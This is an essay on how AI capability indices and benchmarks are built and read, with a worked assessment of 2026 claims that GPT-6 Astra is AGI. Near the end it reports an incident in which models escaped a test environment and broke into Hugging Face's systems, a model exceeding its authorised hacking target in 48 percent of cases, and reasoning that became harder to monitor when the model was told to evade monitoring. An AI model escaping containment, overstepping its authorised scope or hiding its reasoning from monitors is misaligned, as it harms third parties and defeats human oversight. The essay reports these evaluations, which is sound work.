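The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average would be unfair, since few models have taken every test and older models mostly took easier ones. Epoch AI therefore uses item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model m should get on a benchmark b:

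$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast scores rise with ability around that point. A program estimates all these numbers together from the published scores. It rates a benchmark as difficult if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it.

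Two of the benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, Chollet's puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. Suppose a new model scores 85 percent on ARC-AGI. Solving the formula for ability gives

$$C = 145.4 + \frac{\ln(0.85/0.15)}{0.21} \approx 153.7.$$

The same 85 percent on WeirdML would imply an ability of about 167. A model with an ability of 153.7 should score only about 66 percent there.

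Real scores don't always agree so well. A model that scores 90 percent on ARC-AGI and 50 percent on WeirdML has an ability of 156 by ARC-AGI and 145 by WeirdML. If the tests are equally noisy, the combined estimate ends up nearer the ARC-AGI figure, because that test's steeper slope measures ability more precisely. An estimate of 154 would predict about 67 percent on WeirdML, which is 17 points too high. The index would still report one number, because its formula allows each model only one ability, so an ECI score is not evidence that a model has a single general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents this as the simplest statistical framework possible.

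The scores also have no human reference point. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and its *FAQ* explains that a score is meaningful only in comparison with those of other models. The *FAQ* also warns that a highly specialised model may score low and that the index overrates models whose developers have optimised for particular benchmarks.

GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 when it came out, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If the rival scores 50 percent, a model with a two-point lead should score about 60 percent on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, but only 54 percent on one as shallow as WeirdML. When Lee calculated separate values by subject, Astra had a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167.

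### What correlated scores show

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers use factor analysis to find how few underlying factors could explain this pattern. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, as psychologists do in people. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one dimension accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in its benchmark scores. But *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell and others, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) described the results better than one.

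A strong common factor may reflect general intelligence, or it may arise because larger and newer models have had more of everything, including text, computation and practice on each kind of test. If it reflects general intelligence, whatever makes a model better at mathematics also makes it better at law, and a model with enough of it should be good at nearly everything. If it comes from having more of everything, scores would rise together even if the skills were unrelated.

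Someone with the data can check how much of a correlation size explains. If two tests X and Y correlate with each other and with model size S, the correlation that remains among models of equal size is

$$r_{XY\cdot S} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XS}\,r_{YS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XS}^2)(1-r_{YS}^2)}}.$$

Suppose scores on a coding test and a history test correlate at 0.81, and each correlates at 0.90 with model size. The correlation between the tests is zero after controlling for size, so among models of the same size, those that score higher on coding don't tend to score higher on history. If the two tests had correlated at 0.90 instead, a correlation of about 0.47 would remain, and size could not fully explain the relationship between them.

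Kearns analyzed another set of results and found a dominant factor that looked like a proxy for model size. Kearns sees the same problem in the main dimension found by Ruan and colleagues. That is a good reason not to call the factor "intelligence", but it doesn't rule out a general ability, because size might produce one. If larger models reason better about everything, comparing only models of equal size removes most of the variation in that ability.

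Factor analysis can't settle this, but judging a claim of AGI may not require settling it. A common factor describes how models differ from one another, not how good they are. Test scores from a class of six-year-olds would show one too. A more useful test is whether the factor predicts results on a new kind of task. In March 2026 the models that led on established benchmarks all scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The harness was partly responsible, but strong results elsewhere had not guaranteed even a modest score on unfamiliar games.

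A single scale fits even less well when it includes people. The LessWrong post *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to Epoch AI's data and points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single difficulty value can be right for both. The post tries four abilities per test-taker instead of one. Anyone who claims that a system has "reached human level" on a combined scale first has to show that the scale fits humans.

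### What an average hides

A system that scores 100, 100 and 0 on three tests has an arithmetic mean of 67. Its geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is 0. Both belong to one family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. The lower p is, the less a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another.

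| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 90, 90, 30 | 70 | 62 | 30 |
| 100, 100, 0 | 67 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean seems closer to what people mean by generality, but a zero in any one field makes the whole score zero. A safety filter that blocks every task in one field can therefore give an otherwise excellent system a score of zero. GPT-5 got no points for storing memories in the profile drawn up by Hendrycks and colleagues, so its geometric mean would be 0, the same as for a system that can do nothing. It is probably better to publish the ordinary average next to the lowest score and explain why that score is low.

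An average can also hide which tasks within a single test a system fails. Dhar and colleagues plot a system's success rate against task difficulty. Two systems may each solve half the tasks, with one solving all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, while the other fails at random, including on trivial tasks. Their averages are equal, but only the first system's failures are easy to anticipate.

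Dhar and colleagues then measure generality as the inverse of how widely a system's successes spread across difficulty levels. This works badly as a general measure. By their formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets a generality of about 0.11, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 20 gets 0.04, even though it can solve everything the first can and more. The curve is much more informative than the number they derive from it.

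Researchers often call an uneven profile of abilities "jagged". Raw scores can exaggerate the unevenness because some tests are harder than others. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78 percent on reasoning questions. On knowledge questions, Opus scored 58 percent and Astra scored 50 percent. These scores show that Astra is weaker than Opus on the knowledge questions, though the two are level in reasoning. They don't prove that either model is worse at knowledge than at reasoning, since people might also find the knowledge questions harder.

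Some of the most important gaps may not appear in any index. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one reviewer's impression, backed by mostly negative user feedback, but a benchmark with precise instructions probably wouldn't reveal such a weakness.

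### How Artificial Analysis changed its index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, so its results depend on which tests the company includes and how much each one counts. The company changed both in September 2026, within days of Astra's launch.

On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 points, the same as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Fable 5.1. The company's page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, ranked it eighth of 202 models, but four days later, after two revisions, it was tied for first.

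| Date in 2026 | Version | Leader | GPT-6 Astra | Weight on private tests |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 3 September | 4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (66) | 61 | 20% |
| 7 September | 4.3 | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (53) | 53 | 45% |
| 27 October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | 57 | 60% |
| 17 November | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | 57 | 60% |

In the first revision, on 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that had become saturated. It added AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, and GDP.pdf, which tests questions about long documents. On 7 September it moved to a harder version of Terminal-Bench and replaced a customer-service test with one on automating business workflows. It said it wanted more realistic tasks, less saturation and more private questions to prevent gaming. It had planned the changes for months as part of version 5 and held them back to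 keep the index stable during major launches, but decided frontier models were improving too fast to wait.

These are sensible reasons, and nothing suggests that the company set out to help OpenAI. Fable 5.1 beat Astra on AA-Briefcase, which got the largest weight of any test. Still, several changes favoured Astra. It had done slightly worse than Sol on the old customer-service test. On the new Terminal-Bench, it beat Fable by 59.1 to 52.0 percent, and because that test has a weight of 10 percent, the lead alone gives Astra a 0.7-point advantage on the index. Astra had not improved between the Thursday and the Monday. The two rankings averaged different tests, and neither was wrong.

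Close rankings can also depend on the weights alone. In version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released in October, Opus 5.5 led Astra by 58 to 57. Opus scored four points higher on FrontierCode, a programming test, and Astra scored four points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. Each test counts for 15 percent of the total score. Moving 12.5 percentage points of weight from the programming test to the science test would eliminate the one-point lead. The same revision widened the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weights model, one that anyone can download or will soon be able to, from 3 points to 12.

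Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first as of 17 November, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5, so the original GPT-6 Astra was fifth at best. PYMNTS reports a score of 65 for Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz reports that in late November Fable 5.2 still led at its highest effort setting but tied with its rivals at 62 one setting lower.

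Other rankings put different models first. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in Arena's vote on chat replies for 23 to 29 November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 25-point gap means that voters would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to Fable 5.2 about 54 percent of the time.

For a claim of AGI, the index's coverage matters more than which model ranks first. The index gives a quarter of its weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and a "general" category of two question-and-answer tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. It is mainly text-based and in English. A model could get a perfect score without being tested on most of social life or on anything a worker learns over months on the job. In version 5, models still had a lot of room to improve on all nine tests, and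 no model led on more than three.

### Sudden jumps

Scores sometimes stay near zero through several generations of models and then shoot up. Such a jump can look like the arrival of a new ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a task has L steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts, then the chance of success is

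$$P = p^L.$$

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 30 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% |

The model improved steadily, but someone who sees only the results for 30 steps might conclude that it had no ability at 0.80 accuracy and had made a breakthrough at 0.99. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps in the arithmetic scores of models in the GPT-3 family became smooth curves when they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring the whole answer to be right. They also found that more than 92 percent of the reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade.

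Current benchmarks use strict rules too. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Astra passed 33.2 percent and Fable 5.1 passed 26.2 percent. If every task had the same number of criteria and errors were independent, those results would correspond to meeting 91.7 and 90.0 percent of the criteria. The seven-point lead would then reflect a difference of less than two points in the share of criteria met.

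Jason Wei, who led the original work on emergent abilities, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that users often need the whole answer to be right. Someone who asks for a sum has no use for an answer with only most of its digits correct. A business can start delegating a 30-step job to a model when its success rate on the whole job rises from 4 to 74 percent, even if it improved gradually at each step. The model has become much more useful, whether or not it has gained a new mental faculty.

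Others dispute that scoring explains every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until they could predict text well enough, then improved, even under scoring that gives partial credit. Practice on the type of task in the test may explain some of these jumps. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave models equal practice before comparing them and found that jumps gradually disappeared as this training continued.

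A judge can ask for partial-credit scores alongside the strict ones. On the business-workflow test, Astra scored 68.5 percent with partial credit but completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6 percent of the tasks. A rise in both scores together would be much better evidence of a real leap than a sharp rise in the strict score alone. Partial credit also helps judges avoid the opposite mistake of assuming that a model is making no progress because its strict score is stuck near zero.

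### Where a trend starts

METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models complete half the time, have grown roughly exponentially. The estimated growth rate depends on which models the trend line includes. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of about 196 days from all models since 2019, 131 days from those since 2023, and 89 days from those since 2024. The table shows how much projections from a 16-hour horizon differ at these rates, counting a working month as 167 hours.

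| Models since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 15 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |

One reason to start in 2024 is that companies began that year to release models trained to reason at length before answering, and a change in method can change the rate of progress. But a line through two years of data is based on few models, and anyone who picks the starting point after seeing the graph can find a steep stretch. A forecaster should give a reason for the starting year that doesn't depend on the slope, and also show the results for other starting years.

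Errors in individual horizons can have little effect on the trend. METR thought its estimates for the best models might be about 30 percent too high. Lowering only the latest point by that much removes about half a doubling. Two years at 89 days per doubling contain about eight doublings, so the doubling time would rise only to about 95 days.

The choice of scale also affects how dramatic progress looks. Epoch AI reports that when it launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon. Steady linear growth in the ECI would therefore appear as exponential growth in METR's horizon. Neither scale shows how far away human-level generality is, because the ECI has no reference score for human performance and METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

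### Whether narrow progress leads to general intelligence

All such extrapolations assume that more of the same progress would end in general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he describes how researchers repeatedly took an early success as the start of a continuous path to human intelligence. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, programs could discuss and rearrange toy blocks in a simulated world. Researchers expected to extend them to the real world, but could not give them the common sense this required. Dreyfus credits his brother Stuart with comparing this to a monkey that climbs a tree and thinks it has made progress towards landing on the moon. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists the same assumption as the first of four fallacies, and includes the chess computer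 Deep Blue among the systems that people hailed as a first step.

The usual answer is that recent progress has been broad. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a single language model can now write software, solve research-level physics problems and answer questions about contracts. Language models may even help with physical tasks. Artificial Analysis has a small research preview that tests how well they plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, and the leading models could do most of the basic tasks. Dreyfus's main example of a missing ingredient was common sense, and that objection is also much weaker against systems that answer everyday questions this well.

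Broad improvement is a better answer to Mitchell's example than to the underlying objection, because a company that trains its model separately on code, physics and contracts may be climbing many trees at once. New versions also don't always improve on every test. GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on several of the tests in the September index, and GPT-6.2 Sol lost 14 points on a test of questions about software because it left out key facts more often. Such setbacks are easier to explain if developers improve skills one by one than if one general ability is rising, although a change in style could also lower scores on particular tests while a general ability grows.

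The monkey comparison is convincing because everyone knows that trees end far below the moon, but nobody has shown where the present methods end. A sceptic who expects a ceiling should name an ability that will stay out of reach as scores elsewhere rise. Someone who expects general intelligence soon should predict that the lowest scores will catch up, including on tests that developers have never seen. How those lowest scores change over the next few model generations would be better evidence for either side than another rise in the average.

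## Worked example: the claim that GPT-6 Astra is general intelligence

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within a week, OpenAI's president and the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train the model, had both linked it to AGI. They made several claims, some much easier to test than others.

### Who said what

*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He said Astra might mark the arrival of AGI ("I think it might be about this model") and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives more of the first quotation, in which Brockman imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking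 when AGI was created.

A few days later he wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). No test of Astra could refute this claim, because it would still be true if Astra fell short but its successor qualified. His personal belief is a claim about the present, but he didn't say which definition of AGI he meant.

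OpenAI as a company was more careful, using "AGI" in its launch announcement only in the names of benchmarks. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) both note that the company did not officially claim to have built AGI. According to the Hindustan Times, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier.

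OpenAI did make other sweeping claims. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on its developer forum, begins "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." Taken literally, this comes close to claiming AGI for computer work, but it is best read as advertising. OpenAI's own results contradict the literal claim, since Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows that run across several applications.

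Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further than OpenAI and wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors behind Astra and the 400,000 still to come. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* points out that he profits from sales of such processors and had recently called the term "AGI" effectively meaningless. His commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but he gave no evidence by which to judge it.

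It was also Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents, and if AGI had already arrived then, it didn't arrive with Astra.

### The responses

ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied the most quoted score, called Astra a step change but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its post explains that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Chollet and his co-founder, Mike Knoop, reviewed the post before publication.

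When ARC Prize released the games in the spring, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. The September post draws the same conclusion from Astra's result. Critics could still accuse ARC Prize of moving the goalposts, because according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, it said at the release that the games would warn of the arrival of true AGI, which is a stronger claim than Chollet's.

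Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, replied that "Huang gave no evidence and no definitions". According to Business Today, he shared a ten-point definition of AGI and judged that Astra met only one or two of the points. Unlike Huang, Marcus names his conditions, so others can check and dispute them. However, a critic's list needs as much scrutiny as a company's, and the count of one or two is Marcus's own judgment.

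Some people thought AGI had arrived even before Astra. Semafor reported in the spring that Mark Gubrud, the physicist who coined the term, had recently said so. Every leading model then scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so his standard must have differed from Chollet's.

Live Science reports another objection, that Astra's 99.9 percent depended on a harness unavailable to rival developers. Rivals can, however, use their own software. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with a provider adapter and 49.8 percent with the Standard harness, in results ARC Prize released on 4 December. Faisal also reports that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent with an adapter, and that Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2 percent.

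### The checks in order

Brockman and Huang did not define general intelligence, so the claim tested in the table is that Astra has human-level ability across a very wide range of tasks. "Supported" means published evidence makes the step likely to hold. "Unsupported" means the evidence is insufficient or suggests the step does not hold, and "unknown" means nobody outside OpenAI has the evidence needed to decide.

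| Question | Evidence for Astra | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the claim have definite content? | Brockman and Huang named no tasks and no pass mark | Unsupported | A task list and pass mark fixed before testing |
| Do the tests measure the ability meant? | Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to work out unfamiliar games without instructions | Supported, for learning such games | A shortcut that earns high scores without learning the rules |
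| Are the tasks and answer keys sound? | At least two people completed every ARC-AGI-3 game | Supported | A random audit that finds many undeserved passes |
| Would the scores hold on new questions? | Astra scored 39 percent on exploiting recent browser flaws | Unknown | Results on games that nobody has ever sent to OpenAI |
| Do the testing conditions fit the claim? | The best ARC-AGI-3 score used settings like those in OpenAI's products | Supported, for the product | Much lower scores from the version customers use |
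| Did the system do the task? | Astra never left its permitted target in a test that OpenAI ran | Unknown | Outsiders reading a random sample of successful attempts |
| Is the comparison with people fair? | Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels | Supported, for the games | A sample of people with a reason to save moves |
| Do the results carry over to real work? | Astra scored 9.6 percent on GDPx | Unsupported | A blind comparison with professionals on randomly chosen jobs |
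| Do the results add up to generality? | Astra leads in mathematics but trails rivals on several other tests | Unsupported | Human-level scores in its weakest areas |

Most of the support for the claim comes from one set of games. A reader who doubts that these games represent intelligence has little reason to accept the claim, which would also require evidence about abilities the games don't test.

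The cybersecurity results show why it is hard to know whether Astra's scores would hold on new questions. Astra solved all of ExploitBench, in which systems turn known software flaws into working attacks. Models might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI also tested them on flaws from the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100 to 39 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5 to 11.5 percent, even with the less restrictive limits. The older flaws may have been familiar to both models, or the new ones may be harder to exploit. OpenAI warns that some of the new ones may be impossible to exploit.

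Mathematics provides better evidence of new ability. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra can't have memorised the answer, because nobody knew it. But "helped" doesn't specify how much of the work people did, and one discovery doesn't show how often the model succeeds at research.

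The announcement also mixes results from different versions of the system. Astra got its perfect ExploitBench score without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, and the version OpenAI launched refuses to write the kind of attacks this benchmark requires. Anyone judging the product therefore has to leave out the abilities that OpenAI has blocked. Someone judging the underlying model can count them, but then has to consider how that model performs without OpenAI's other software.

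OpenAI's evidence on gaming comes from a test modelled on a July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI gave each model a very hard or impossible hacking task and recorded whether it went beyond its authorised target. Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. ARC Prize likewise saw no sign that Astra tried to break out when it could run its own code during the games.

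Both findings are encouraging, but OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where it was told to evade monitoring, so clean transcripts are weaker evidence for Astra than they would be for Sol. OpenAI also says that Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

The evidence against generality includes figures that OpenAI published. Its own results table includes Astra's flat score on the Artificial Analysis index, which Live Science presents as contradicting OpenAI's results. The table also has Astra behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, with 57.2 percent against 65.0 percent. A model can trail a rival without falling below human level, and few of the tests in the table come with a human score. The results therefore show that Astra's lead is uneven much more clearly than they show where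 it falls short of people.

Reliability is another gap. Live Science reports a hallucination rate for Astra of 4.2 percent in OpenAI's internal test and 51 percent in one by Artificial Analysis. With results this far apart, the tests must use different questions or count different things, so neither figure shows how often an ordinary user will get a false answer.

### What follows under each definition

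Business Standard notes that the 2018 definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", requires both breadth and autonomy. Astra has become more autonomous. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and about 75 minutes for Sol.

The evidence on breadth is much thinner. OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Live Science reports that on Artificial Analysis's version of the test, Astra ranked well below Sol's earlier position. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten GPT-6 Astra by 6.2 points on a successor test, GDPval v2. OpenAI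 must therefore have tested the older model by then, but a difference between two models doesn't show whether either outperforms a professional.

The evidence supports the claim that Astra can do many computer tasks with little supervision and does them better than most earlier models. It doesn't support the claim that Astra meets the charter's criterion of "most economically valuable work", especially since that phrase includes physical jobs.

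Astra's case is strongest under ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". With its reasoning preserved, Astra learned new games in fewer moves than the median person who finished them, so it was as efficient as a human on those games if efficiency is measured in moves.

It is a poor description if efficiency means energy or money. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a player's brain activity costs about 0.067 cents per game. Astra's best run cost around $342 per game, about half a million times as much. This comparison overstates the gap, because OpenAI's price also covers hardware, staff and profit, while the human figure covers only energy. Even so, a definition that requires human efficiency has to specify which resource it means.

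The larger problem is the word "any", because a high score on ARC-AGI-3 is not enough to establish that a system can learn other skills. According to Faisal, a team called Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, using a system that runs offline. A system built for this one contest can therefore score highly. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, but the two systems played different games under different conditions, so the figures don't show which is better. Evidence of Astra's breadth has to come from elsewhere. The strongest conclusion is that Astra, with its maker's memory settings, learns one kind of closed, unfamiliar environment about as efficiently as people do.

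ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas. If ordinary people find those tasks easy and Astra's successors fail them, that will count against any claim to AGI under Chollet's 2024 criterion. But few people invent things on demand, and if people also find the tasks hard, a low AI score will be much weaker evidence against such a claim.

Astra very probably scores higher than GPT-5's 57 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, where AGI requires all 100 points. Its mathematical achievements can't raise its score above GPT-5's, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, but GPT-5 left plenty of room for improvement in visual processing and on-the-spot reasoning.

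Long-term memory is the main obstacle to meeting this definition. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3 percent on finding details in texts of about 500,000 to 1 million tokens. It also reports that in Codex, its programming tool, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably treat both abilities as ways of making up for missing long-term memory. If they gave Astra no points for storing memories and full marks for everything else, it would score 90. The published results contain no evidence that Astra meets the definition, and they don't show how close it is.

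### The opposite claim about GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. A sceptic could have concluded from this score that language models can't learn new environments, and the same checks apply to that claim.

The "can't" claim is definite and therefore easy to refute, because a single genuine success disproves it. Sol completed all six levels of an unfamiliar game when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning.

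The sceptic also can't tell from the score whether Sol learned the games slowly or failed to learn most of them. Under the squared scoring rule, a system that completed every level with 3.6 times as many moves as the baseline would get only 7.7 percent, even though it had learned every game, if slowly. A system that played 8 percent of the games well and made no progress in the rest would score about the same. Only the replays can show which case is closer to Sol's performance.

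The testing conditions matter a great deal. With OpenAI's settings, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, much closer to the average human tester's estimated 48 percent than the headline score suggested. Faulty tasks are an unlikely explanation for the low headline score, since people had completed all the games. Leaked questions can't explain it either, because leaks raise scores.

Finally, the claim was about a whole class of models, and the evidence for such a broad claim was already weakening. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives a score of 0.26 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in March. Some of the later improvement may come from more lenient scoring. The Decoder describes the baseline as the second-best of ten players, while ARC Prize's September post uses the median of those who finished. If second place took 30 moves and the median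 was 40, the change would multiply a system's score on that level by about 1.8. That can't explain a thirtyfold rise from GPT-5.4 to Sol, let alone Astra's 62.7 percent with the Standard harness two months later.

Sol's result did support the narrower conclusion that the model learned these games much less efficiently than successful human players when the harness discarded its reasoning. A sceptic who accepts only the Standard harness must also accept Astra's 62.7 percent, and one who prefers OpenAI's settings must accept Sol's 38.3 percent in July. Either way, the claim that such models can't learn new environments is false.
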